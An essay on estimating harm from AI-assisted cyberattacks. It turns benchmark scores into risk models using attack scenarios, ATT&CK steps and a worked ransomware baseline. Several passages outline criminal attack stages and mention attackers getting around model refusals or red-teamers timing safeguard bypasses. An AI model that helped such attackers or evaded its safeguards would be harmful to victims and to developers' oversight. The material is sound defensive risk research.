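# Forecasting harm from future AI models with attack scenarios and benchmark results

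## What a benchmark score does and does not say about harm

Forecasting harm from an AI model means estimating how much damage people could do with it, ideally before they have it. Much of the work so far concerns computer security, where attacks are frequent and analysts can measure most of the damage in money. Analysts describe an attack as a series of steps, estimate how likely an attacker is to complete them without AI, and then estimate how much a model of a given ability would change that likelihood. Evidence about ability comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers use to compare models.

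Developers often publish benchmark results when they release a model. One benchmark, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking exercises. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, solved about 20% of them, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that year, solved about 60%. Both models are old by now, but the problem of interpreting such scores remains. Somebody who runs a company's network wants to know how much more damage attackers will do because such a model exists, and nobody can work that out from the score alone. The share of solved exercises tripled, but the damage may not have tripled, or risen at all.

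### From a solved exercise to a real attack

Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, a format from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, inside a system, and the solver has to break the system to read it. Submitting the right string solves the task, so marking takes no judgement. In the Cybench task "Unbreakable", a program restricts what the user may type and then runs the input as code. The solver must find an input that gets past the restrictions and still does something useful. The fastest human team took 123 minutes to solve it (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*).

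A model that solves the "Unbreakable" exercise has a skill that real attackers use, but the exercise ends when the model finds the flag. A criminal who has got that far still has to find something worth stealing, on a network whose owner may be watching, and turn it into money.

Risk analysts define a hazard as a source of danger and harm as the damage that actually happens. Risk combines how likely the hazard is to cause harm with how bad that harm would be. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard for everyone but a much greater risk to people crossing it in a rowboat than to passengers on an ocean liner. A model's hacking skill is a hazard, and a benchmark score is a rough measure of that skill. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, accordingly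 treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output.

The other inputs are facts about people and networks. One is whether attackers want the tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, expect attackers to adopt it if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them get past existing defences. How much harm follows depends on who adopts it and what their goals are.

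Attackers also need access to a model's abilities. A developer may train the model to refuse criminal requests, so an attacker must either get around the safeguards or obtain a copy of the model that he can run himself. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues therefore separated the chance that an attacker gains access from the chance that he succeeds once he has it, and asked their experts only about the second. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to include access in the estimate. The developer first estimates the risk from an assistant without safeguards, then lowers that estimate according to how much time testers needed to find ways around the safeguards.

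Phishing, the sending of fake messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money, shows that a model's skill at a harmful task can be a poor guide to the harm that follows. Several studies found that language models write effective phishing mail. Yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the mail was probably not what limited phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible mail on purpose, so that only the most gullible people answer. If he is right, researchers who tested models for fluent, convincing mail were testing the wrong skill.

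I would not rely heavily on two counts of reported attacks from so early a period, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that slow adoption would produce the same pattern. By the end of 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues could cite cases in which AI systems had given attackers meaningful help. The narrower point still holds that a skill adds little harm where attackers already had enough of it.

### The risk equation

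To get from skill to harm, an analyst picks a scenario, meaning a described attack with a given kind of attacker, target and method, and estimates four quantities, the risk factors:

risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The result is the expected average damage per year, measured in money. Each factor has a baseline value, estimated for attackers who get no real help from AI. Uplift is the change from the baseline when the attackers use a model.

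Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that 100 criminal groups break into small online shops to steal and sell card details. Each group tries ten shops a year. A group gets into the shop's system in 25% of its attempts. Once inside, it finds and copies the card details in 40% of cases, and once it has them, it manages to sell them in 50%. The last two figures are conditional probabilities: each gives the chance of one event on the assumption that another has already happened. The 40% applies only to shops that a group has broken into. Multiplied together, the three figures give the chance that an attempt succeeds as a whole:

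0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 5%

Now the groups get a model that is good at finding flaws in web shops. It raises the chance of a break-in from 25% to 40% but doesn't help with the two later steps, so the overall chance becomes 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 8%. Break-ins also take less time, so each group tries 15 shops a year. Twenty new groups join in because the work is easier, and all the groups can now attack somewhat larger shops, where there is more to steal.

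| Risk factor | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $1.0 million | $3.6 million |

The uplift is $2.6 million a year, or a factor of 3.6. An analyst who looked only at the chance of success would have estimated $1.6 million of damage and missed most of the increase. Looking only at the score could also lead an analyst to overestimate the harm. Even a model that made every break-in succeed would raise the overall chance of success no higher than 20%, because the groups would still have to find and sell the card details. Shop owners can also use the same model to find and fix security flaws, which might make breaking in harder than it was before.

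Kaplan and Garrick call the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it treats a frequent small loss as equal to a rare enormous one. The shop thefts succeed 50 times a year and cost $20,000 each. An attack that succeeds once in a hundred years and costs $100 million has the same expected damage, $1 million a year, but hardly anyone would prepare for the two in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick define a risk as a list of answers to three questions about what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Plotting the list gives a curve that shows how likely the damage is to exceed any given amount. The expected damage is only the mean of that curve, but it is still the most convenient figure for comparing a world with AI and one without, provided that the analyst also reports the spread around it.

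### Where the method comes from

The method was developed to assess a kind of accident that had never happened. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident at a nuclear power plant. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that he proposed adding up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures.

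*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains the two kinds of diagram his team used. An event tree runs forward in time from an initial problem, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails. Every branch has a probability, and every path ends in an outcome, from safe shutdown to a damaged core. A fault tree works backward from a failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it, joined by AND where all must occur and by OR where one is enough. Engineers often combine the two, using a fault tree to calculate the probability that a safety system fails and entering that probability at a branch of the event tree.

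Limited data made the 1975 study's calculations uncertain, but its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data supported, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). An outside committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the methodology. The commission still disavowed the executive summary, and its own history describes the disavowal as "a public humiliation". Forecasters of AI misuse have less data than Rasmussen had, and so more reason to state the uncertainty alongside their estimates.

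Some critics of the study objected that nobody can list every accident, and they worried about the scenarios the team had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that an analyst can add an "other" category and estimate its probability like that of any other category, starting from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. I find this reply more convincing for pipe failures than for attacks. A new AI model may make possible attacks that have never happened before, and their absence from the record is then weak evidence that they won't happen.

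Unlike pipes, attackers also choose what to do. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) adapts the tree to opponents with a goal, using a safe as its example. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. To learn it by eavesdropping, he has to listen in on the owner and also get him to say it. The analyst assigns a cost to each action, adds up the costs where all the actions are necessary, and takes the lowest cost where the thief has alternatives. In one version, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the owner pays his staff enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost of getting in rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to threats.

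Schneier applied the same reasoning to PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Users worried about the length of their encryption keys, but an attacker could much more easily record the victim's keystrokes, so longer keys added almost no safety. A code-breaking benchmark would have misled them in the same way. Lockheed Martin's *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) later gave defenders a simpler model, a sequence instead of a tree. Its "kill chain" divides an intrusion into seven stages, beginning with research on the target, and a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack.

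Researchers began to connect these tools to AI test results in 2025. In March, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues published a pilot study that linked Cybench tasks to a single step, making malware. A team led by Rodriguez started from the kill chain and a collection of more than 12,000 incidents. Its experts identified the steps that use at least a tenth of an attack's resources, and the team then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe that work in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They chose to estimate the likelihood of each step instead of the resources it needs, because they expect likelihoods to carry over more easily to other dangers, such as biological weapons. Their group has since built nine models of cyberattacks this way.

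### Capability thresholds and risk estimates

AI developers mostly use "if-then" rules, which don't require anyone to estimate the risk. If a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of a dangerous capability, the developer adds a specified safeguard, such as tighter security or a delay in release. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks based on such thresholds.

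Murray, Quarks and colleagues object that the developer then cannot know whether the safeguard is enough. In the example of the online shops, a rule might require stricter refusals once a model solves half of a set of break-in exercises. The developer could follow it without learning whether the refusals had cut the extra $2.6 million to $2 million or to almost nothing. Such rules also treat each capability separately. A model may stay below the limits for finding software flaws and for deceiving people, and still be dangerous to a company whose attackers combine the two. Jackson and colleagues also note that phrases in these rules such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently.

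Most of these critics also propose the alternative, risk estimates, but these are not ready to replace thresholds. A threshold needs one test result, which a developer can have before release, while a risk estimate needs the number of attackers, their habits and how much money they take, much of which is guesswork. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to a figure because it looks precise.

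Still, setting a threshold involves guesswork. Anyone who decides to act when a model solves half the exercises has some idea of the harm that could follow beyond that point, but hasn't written it down. If they write it down as four factors and a list of steps, another expert can say which number is wrong. Thresholds and harm estimates are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Murray, Barrett and colleagues want to be able to state that if a model scores above a certain level, one can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. That is an if-then rule that specifies the harm, and some lawmakers have also begun to define their limits in deaths and dollars.

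## Choosing an attack scenario and breaking it into steps

An analyst has to pick a particular attack before estimating its chance of success, because that chance is very different for a teenager guessing passwords than for a foreign intelligence service. SaferAI, the research organisation that built the nine cyberattack models, explained its choice of attacks in two December 2025 papers, a general one on method and a longer one on cyberattacks.

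In the method paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe an attack by its actor (who attacks), target (whom they attack) and vector (what kind of attack they use). In the cyber paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues treat other differences between attacks as consequences of these three. The target largely determines how good the defences are, and the actor and vector together show what the attacker wants. They measure all harm in dollars to compare scenarios, although they acknowledge that an attack on critical infrastructure can also kill people.

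### From 560 combinations to nine

For each of the three features, SaferAI started from an existing list so that other teams could repeat the exercise. The attacker categories are based on the work of RAND, an American research institute, which sorts hacking operations into five tiers of "operational capacity". OC1 covers amateur attempts by hobbyists, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND ranks operations rather than attackers, so Murray, Quarks and colleagues define an OC3 attacker as one who can carry out operations up to OC3 but no harder. Their example is a criminal group of about ten people with roughly $1 million.

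The targets come from American and British government lists of critical sectors, such as banking, health care and energy. The seven attack types come from Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). They include phishing, malware and denial of service, in which attackers flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Multiplying the five tiers by the 16 sectors on the American list and the seven attack types gives 560 combinations, the figure that Murray, Barrett and colleagues report.

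Many of these combinations describe attacks that hardly ever happen, such as hobbyists breaking into well-guarded defence companies. SaferAI favoured attacks that are common in the historical record. It removed scenarios that were unrealistic, that closely resembled another on the list, or in which it expected AI to make no real difference. It also merged the sectors into four broad groups of targets and replaced some attack types, such as phishing, that are only the first step of a longer attack. Four cybersecurity experts helped revise the list several times. These choices involved judgement, and another team could reasonably have chosen a different nine scenarios.

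| Model | Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Businesses with money or valuable data | Deceptive messages, including fake payment requests |
| Data breach | OC2 | Businesses with money or valuable data | Bought passwords, then data theft and extortion |
| Access broker | OC2 | Businesses with money or valuable data | Phishing and password-stealing malware, to gain access and sell it |
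| Denial of service | OC3 | Businesses with money or valuable data | Traffic from many machines at once |
| Ransomware, small company | OC3 | Small enterprise | Flaw in internet-facing software, then double extortion |
| Ransomware, large company | OC3 | Large enterprise | Flaw in internet-facing software, then double extortion |
| Sabotage, small facility | OC4 | Small industrial or infrastructure site | Crossing from the office network to the machine controls |
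| Sabotage, large facility | OC4 | Large industrial or infrastructure site | Crossing from the office network to the machine controls |
| Espionage | OC5 | Government, defence, communications | Malware that keeps changing its code, then data theft |

In the two ransomware models, the same kind of attacker targets companies of different sizes, and the two sabotage models use the same setup with facilities of different sizes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues paired the models this way to find out whether AI lets attackers take on larger victims that used to be too well defended.

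SaferAI chose attacks in which it expected AI to help, so the share of its scenarios that show uplift is a poor guide to cyberattacks in general. Selecting scenarios based on past attacks also tends to exclude attacks that nobody could carry out before AI, a gap that worried critics of the reactor study. Murray, Barrett and colleagues tried to compensate by including a few novel elements, such as the possibility that AI could overwhelm previously sufficient defences by attacking faster and more widely.

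### Tactics and techniques

To turn a scenario into steps, SaferAI used ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour in real intrusions from the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK separates tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate goals, from techniques, which are the methods of reaching them. For example, getting into the network is a tactic, and sending an employee an infected attachment is a technique for it. The version SaferAI used has 14 tactics.

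Schneier's attack trees would have been more precise, since an analyst can draw every route through a particular network. Murray, Quarks and colleagues decided against them because one network can't represent all the others, data on individual networks are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities. They also preferred ATT&CK to the seven-stage kill chain, because its 14 tactics let them describe a hobbyist's short attack and a state's long one in the same terms.

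Attackers skip some of the catalogue's tactics, repeat others and change the order. SaferAI simplifies this by asking experts for one probability per tactic, which has to cover every time the attacker needs that tactic. For example, a group spreading through a network may have to jump between machines many times, and later jumps are often easier because the same trick works again. Each step either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if every step does.

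### Ransomware against a small company

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money for the key. In SaferAI's scenario, the attackers are an OC3 group working as an affiliate of a larger criminal business. That business supplies the ransomware and a website for publishing stolen data, often handles the negotiations, and takes about a fifth of the ransom. The affiliate breaks into the network and carries out the attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues based the scenario on businesses such as LockBit, which was behind about 1,700 attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023.

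The victim has 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million, at the upper end of what people usually call a small company. It gets the basics of security right but can't operate without its computers, as is typical of logistics firms, factories and retailers. The group finds it by scanning the internet for systems with a known flaw that the owner hasn't fixed, and hopes for a ransom of around $100,000. The group also practises double extortion: it copies confidential files before encrypting them and threatens to publish them, so the victim still faces a threat even if it can restore its files from good backups.

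An attempt begins when the group tries to exploit a flaw in one company's system. Any scanning before that is preparation. Counting every scan as an attempt would make the number of attempts in the risk equation much larger and the chance of success much smaller, even though the criminals would be doing the same thing. An analyst who takes one of these two factors from a source that counts scans and the other from a source that doesn't will get a meaningless result.

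SaferAI kept 11 of the 14 tactics as steps:

| Tactic | What the group does | Treatment in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scans for vulnerable systems and checks whether the company can pay | Kept, with success assumed |
| Resource development | Obtains malware, servers and code that exploits the flaw | Kept, with success assumed |
| Initial access | Uses the flaw to enter the network | Kept: without it there is no attack |
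| Execution | Runs its own code on the company's machines | Kept: otherwise none of its tools work |
| Persistence | Secures access that survives restarts and changed passwords | Dropped: a fast attack can do without it |
| Privilege escalation | Gains administrator rights | Kept: ordinary users can't reach the important systems |
| Defence evasion | Avoids or disables security software | Dropped: other steps already include it |
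| Credential access | Steals passwords | Dropped: overlaps with privilege escalation |
| Discovery | Locates valuable files and backups | Kept: otherwise the group may miss them |
| Lateral movement | Spreads to other machines | Kept: one locked machine puts little pressure on the company |
| Collection | Gathers confidential files | Kept: otherwise there is nothing to publish |
| Command and control | Stays in contact with its malware | Kept: otherwise it can't direct the attack |
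| Exfiltration | Copies the files out of the network | Kept: otherwise there is nothing to publish |
| Impact | Encrypts files, destroys backups and demands money | Kept, in two parts |

The main rule is that a tactic becomes a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack, however common the tactic is. For example, Murray, Quarks and colleagues left out persistence, which means securing a way back into the system. They cite a finding by Coveware, a firm that handles ransomware cases, that 82% of the attacks it observed at one point in 2022 included persistence, but many groups now finish within a day and don't need it.

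Another rule is to count each way of failing only once. If antivirus software recognises the group's malware, the malware doesn't run, so the chance of success at execution already depends on how well the malware is disguised. A separate step for evading defences would count the same failure again. Reconnaissance and resource development stay in the model but always succeed, because a company can't stop criminals from scanning it or from buying malware elsewhere. A group that fails to prepare can't attack, and the model counts this as fewer attempts. How well a group prepares affects its chance of success at the later steps.

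SaferAI split the last tactic, impact, in two because AI might help with only one part of it. Encrypting files is routine for the attackers, but a language model could help them write threats and negotiate. The risk model therefore has 12 probabilities for 11 tactics. The chance that the company pays the ransom is included in the damage estimate, because a company that refuses still has to pay to recover its systems.

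The main rule doesn't fit every step equally well. A group that fails to copy any files can still harm the company by encrypting them and demanding a ransom. The model counts this attack as a failure, because success means completing the double extortion. Ghost, one of the two groups used as historical examples in the scenario, often takes little data that would hurt its victims if it leaked, according to American authorities. Many of its real attacks would therefore count as failures in the model. An analyst who wants the total damage from ransomware would have to add the partly successful attacks separately.

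### Joining techniques with AND, OR and CHOICE

SaferAI splits a tactic further into techniques when AI would help with some techniques more than others, and includes only the essential ones. It doesn't split a tactic if nobody knows which methods the attackers would use, or if success is so likely that more detail would hardly change the result.

After splitting a tactic into techniques, Murray, Quarks and colleagues join the techniques in one of three ways. AND means the attacker needs all of them. OR means one is enough and the attacker can try them all. CHOICE means one is enough but the attacker can try only one, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the victim.

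Suppose one technique works 50% of the time and another works 40% of the time, independently of the first. With AND, the attacker succeeds in 20% of cases. With OR, he fails only if both techniques fail, so he succeeds in 70%. With CHOICE, the figure lies between 40% and 50%, depending on how often he picks the better technique. The experts could agree on both probabilities and still get results that differ by a factor of 3.5 because they disagree about how the techniques combine.

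In the ransomware scenario, gaining administrator rights is an example of OR, because the group can either exploit another software flaw or copy passwords from a computer's memory. Finding its way around the network is an example of AND, because the group has to identify other machines, shared folders and the files in them. SaferAI still asks for a single estimate for each tactic. It saw no clear benefit in splitting the first, and it knew too little about how attackers do the second to add detail without speculating.

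### How fine to make the steps

SaferAI could have used one probability for the whole attack or dozens for smaller steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues see advantages in both approaches. An expert who estimates the whole attack has to consider the software flaw, the antivirus program, the administrator passwords and the backups together. Narrower questions are easier to answer. From the answers, a company can also see which step to defend, and researchers can see which step they understand least. Most benchmarks test narrow skills, so a narrow step is more likely to match one.

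Splitting an attack into smaller steps helps only if someone has built tests for those steps, and so far benchmarks match the steps less closely than this argument suggests. SaferAI used only two benchmarks for all the risk factors in all nine risk models: Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward hackers for reporting them. Neither tests an AI model's ability to deceive people, although the phishing scenario depends on it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

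Finer steps can also make an estimate worse. Somebody who has investigated many state-run intrusions may know roughly how often the attackers get in, even without knowing every method the attackers use. If the same person estimates phishing, stolen passwords and software flaws separately, the total leaves out other methods, such as bribing an employee. SaferAI therefore keeps initial access as a single step in its scenarios with state-level attackers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that experts may picture different attacks when they answer narrow questions. One may imagine a slow, quiet intrusion and another an intrusion that is over in a night, and the average of their answers may describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

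More steps also make it easier to count the same defence twice. An offline backup can lower the estimate for lateral movement, because the group can't reach it, and the estimate for impact, because the company can use it to restore its files. Murray, Quarks and colleagues noticed this overlap and tried to allow for it. Software that monitors computers for suspicious behaviour is harder to assign to one step. It comes up in their reasoning about execution, privilege escalation, discovery, lateral movement and impact, so an expert could easily lower all five estimates because of one product.

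Even without double counting, splitting an attack into more steps tends to lower the estimate. If an expert gives each of five steps a 90% chance, the implied chance for the whole attack is 59%. If an analyst splits every step in two and the expert keeps answering 90%, the estimate for the same attack falls to 35%. The expert should give higher figures for smaller steps, but people who think in round numbers may not.

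Instead of breaking an attack into steps, an analyst could tell experts everything known about a new AI model and ask them how much damage it will cause in a year. The experts can then consider things that a fixed list of steps leaves out. If an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will take it up. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest victims will already have been hit. These changes could affect the total damage more than any single step does.

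The best reply is that explicit steps show where people disagree. Murray, Quarks and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing detailed but uncertain numbers. If one expert expects $10 million of damage and another expects $100 million, they have little to discuss beyond their general impressions. If both estimate each step, they may find that they disagree mainly about whether AI helps a group spread through a network, which researchers can test.

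The reply is convincing when the disagreement is about a step. But experts could agree on all 12 probabilities and still reject the total because they think the model leaves out how defenders will react. SaferAI chose the structure, and experts who are asked about one step at a time aren't asked whether that structure is right. It would make sense to ask the same experts to estimate the total too. If their answer were far from the calculated figure, the model might be missing something important, or the experts might have misjudged how quickly small chances of failure add up.

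### Looking for expensive steps

Google DeepMind's framework focuses on how much time, money and expertise each step takes the attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger of AI in this field is that it could make easy what used to be slow, expensive or possible only for specialists. For example, an expert may need months to find a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. If AI does part of that work, groups that never had the resources to find such flaws may start to use them.

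Rodriguez and colleagues want to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. To choose these attacks, they drew on their collection of attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Many of the examples they list are modest, such as hackers asking for help with research on a published flaw, with a script, or with making a fraudulent message more persuasive. The collection is good evidence of what attackers seek from AI, but it doesn't show that AI gave them the help they wanted.

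For each attack in the basket, the team looked for bottlenecks, the steps that slow attackers most. It used detailed timelines of past intrusions from Mandiant, Google's security firm, and asked experts how much each phase contributed to the cost of past attacks. To test an AI on these bottlenecks, evaluators measure how long it takes compared with a person or ordinary tools, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. They combine the results into a score for how much the AI could lower the cost of attacks.

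In the first trial, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed, solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges, including one of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them fundamentally new abilities.

Analyzing an attack by cost can highlight different steps than analyzing it by likelihood. The ransomware group is practically certain to obtain its tools, so AI can't raise its chance of success at that step. But AI could save the group several days of work, which a cost analysis would count directly. In SaferAI's model, that saving affects the result only if the experts remember to raise the number of attempts. A step with a low chance of success may be a minor obstacle if the attacker can try again with little time or money.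 Exploiting a known flaw is often like this, because the group can move on to the next vulnerable company.

The two designs also emphasize different parts of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI shows significant potential in reconnaissance, evasion and persistence, which other testers had neglected. In SaferAI's ransomware model, reconnaissance always succeeds, and evasion and persistence are left out as steps to avoid double counting. If a new AI model made attackers much better at hiding, the estimated risk would therefore rise only if the experts considered this when they estimated other steps, such as execution and lateral movement.

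The cost framework has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't produce an estimate of harm. An analyst who knows that a step has become 80% cheaper still needs something like SaferAI's four risk factors to work out how many more attacks criminals will launch and how many will succeed. The cost results would be most useful for estimating two of those factors, the number of attackers and the number of attempts.

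### When no single step holds attackers back

A search for bottlenecks may not find a narrow technical one. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes a case where none was found, a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. GovAI estimates that the attackers would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a power grid so far.

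The attackers could physically damage equipment the grid depends on, or they could trigger a blackout that spreads across the grid and then keep the power from being restored. For either plan, attackers mostly lack the operational capacity to combine many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. GovAI found no single technical skill that was the obstacle.

A list of steps is badly suited to this problem. Each attack on a single site might consist of familiar steps with good chances of success, and AI might improve every one of them, but the attackers would still have to run hundreds of such attacks together. Coordination isn't one of the 14 tactics, and SaferAI treats operational capacity as a fixed feature of the attacker, described by RAND's tiers. If AI let a group of ten organise itself like a state agency, no single step would show the change, so an analyst would have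 to move the group to a higher tier. SaferAI's pairs of small and large targets come closest to capturing this, but each scenario has only one victim at a time.

The amount of damage in a scenario also affects how useful the scenario is for decisions. GovAI considers $100 billion of damage a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at the grid. An AI system that enabled less skilled attackers to do that much damage would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, and fear of retaliation deters them outside of war, so it isn't clear that AI would make them more dangerous in this respect. Attacks that cause $10 billion of damage appear much easier, and GovAI suggests they may provide more useful thresholds.

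## Estimating the risk without AI

To find out how much damage an AI model adds, an analyst first has to estimate the damage without it. If criminals using the model would cause $150 million of damage a year, the model might account for nearly all of it or very little, depending on how much damage the same criminals would cause without it.

For their baseline, Murray, Quarks and colleagues assume that attackers have no AI, or have AI that can't solve even the easiest benchmark task in their study. Most of their statistics cover the two or three years before they wrote, when few attackers used AI. They add that in May 2024 GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks (five of 40). Some attackers in that period may still have had a little help from AI.

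Wherever possible, the team starts with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past, and fills gaps by generalising from individual cases. It uses material from police and government agencies, security companies, consultants and the specialist press. For each value, it gives a most likely figure and a range that it judges 90% likely to contain the true average. The range shows how unsure the team is about that average, not how much individual attacks differ.

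### The baseline for ransomware against a small company

Nobody has a full list of ransomware gangs, so the team started with the affiliates of the large ransomware businesses and narrowed them down. LockBit had about 190 affiliates at its height. The team assumed 150 for each of the three biggest businesses and 50 for each of five others, or 700 in total. It assumed that about 200 of these were groups of ten people. It then assumed that 40% of the groups attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those use double extortion, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a range of 1 to 40.

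Such a chain can depend heavily on a single choice. The team lists other sources that report data theft in 83%, 93% or 96% of ransomware cases. Some gangs now steal data without encrypting anything, so these figures don't measure double extortion exactly. But an analyst who used 83% instead of 40% would have counted 19 groups and roughly doubled the estimated damage.

The team found no figures on how often a group tries to exploit a flaw in a company it has selected, so it calculated the number in three ways:

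- **From working time.** Many attacks fail within a day and a few take ten days, so an average attempt costs about five days of one person's work. A group with six people on attacks could manage six a week. The team halved this to allow for poor coordination, which gives about 150 a year.
- **From past successes.** Records suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year. If one attempt in ten succeeds, ten people make about 350 attempts.
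- **From motivation.** A group probably needs a ransom about once a month to stay together. If one attempt in ten succeeds and 30% of victims pay, that takes 400 attempts.

The team settled on 200 attempts, with a range of 75 to 500, and gave most weight to the calculation based on working time. The other two calculations use a success rate of about 10%, although the team's own steps give 6.4%. At 6.4%, they would yield roughly 550 and 625 attempts, both above the top of the range.

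The records of past successes are also ambiguous. Most list about three to six successes a year per affiliate, which the team treats as a figure for one person. Elsewhere in the same model, an affiliate is a ten-person group. If the records are for groups, a group succeeds perhaps five times a year instead of 35, and would need only about 80 attempts to do so. The team's choice of 200 attempts implies about 13 successes, between these two figures.

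For the chance of success, the team assumed that reconnaissance and resource development always work and estimated the other steps one by one:

| Step | Most likely | Range | Main evidence or argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% | Attackers choose flaws that are easy to exploit, but some firewalls stop them |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% | About half of companies have software that can detect the attack, but skilled attackers often evade it |
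| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% | Only 34% of medium-sized companies ask for a second proof of identity at login |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% | Attackers use normal system functions, which are hard to block |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% | Small networks have few internal barriers, but 34% of companies keep a backup cut off from the network |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% | Only 17% of small businesses encrypt their data |
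| Command and control | 90% | 80–100% | Small companies rarely restrict outgoing traffic |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% | Few small companies have tools that detect stolen data leaving |
| Impact (encryption) | 80% | 60–90% | 58% of backups fail when companies try to restore them |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 6.4%. Almost all the evidence in the last column concerns companies' defences, so the team had to judge how often attackers get past them. The first three steps are the least certain. The chance of completing all three is 21% at the most likely values, but about 1% if all three are at the bottom of their ranges and 73% if all are at the top.

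A successful attack costs the victim $815,000 on average. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, with a range of $300,000 to $1.5 million. The recovery figure comes from a survey by the security company Sophos, which asked companies about their most serious ransomware attack, so it may be higher than the average for all attacks. The other $165,000 is the expected ransom, with a range of $50,000 to $400,000. The team assumed that 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000.

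Sophos reported an average payment of only $106,000 for companies of this size. The team treated that figure as a median and scaled it up to estimate the mean, because a few very large ransoms pull the mean far above the median. It took the scaling factor from ransom demands in an earlier survey, which are a rough substitute for data on payments. Using the unscaled figure would lower the total cost per attack by only about 16%.

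Ten groups making 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $800,000 of damage per success, would cause roughly $102 million of damage a year. This estimate multiplies the most likely values and ignores their ranges.

As a check, the team calculated what the criminals would earn. Each group would take about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or perhaps $150,000 per person after costs. That seems plausible next to the $30,000 salary the team assumes for a Russian security specialist, though one LockBit affiliate took $1.9 million in three years. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned as much, victims would pay about $600 million a year worldwide, reasonably close to the $813 million the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024.

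These checks would catch a tenfold error in ransom income. They can't distinguish 200 attempts with a 6.4% success rate from 400 attempts with a 3.2% success rate, since both produce the same income. The difference matters for forecasting because a model that helps attackers get past a defence has more room to raise the lower rate. The checks also leave out recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the damage.

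### Failures that nobody records

Attackers mostly publicise their successes, and a company may never notice an attack that failed. This makes it hard to use the simpler method of dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts.

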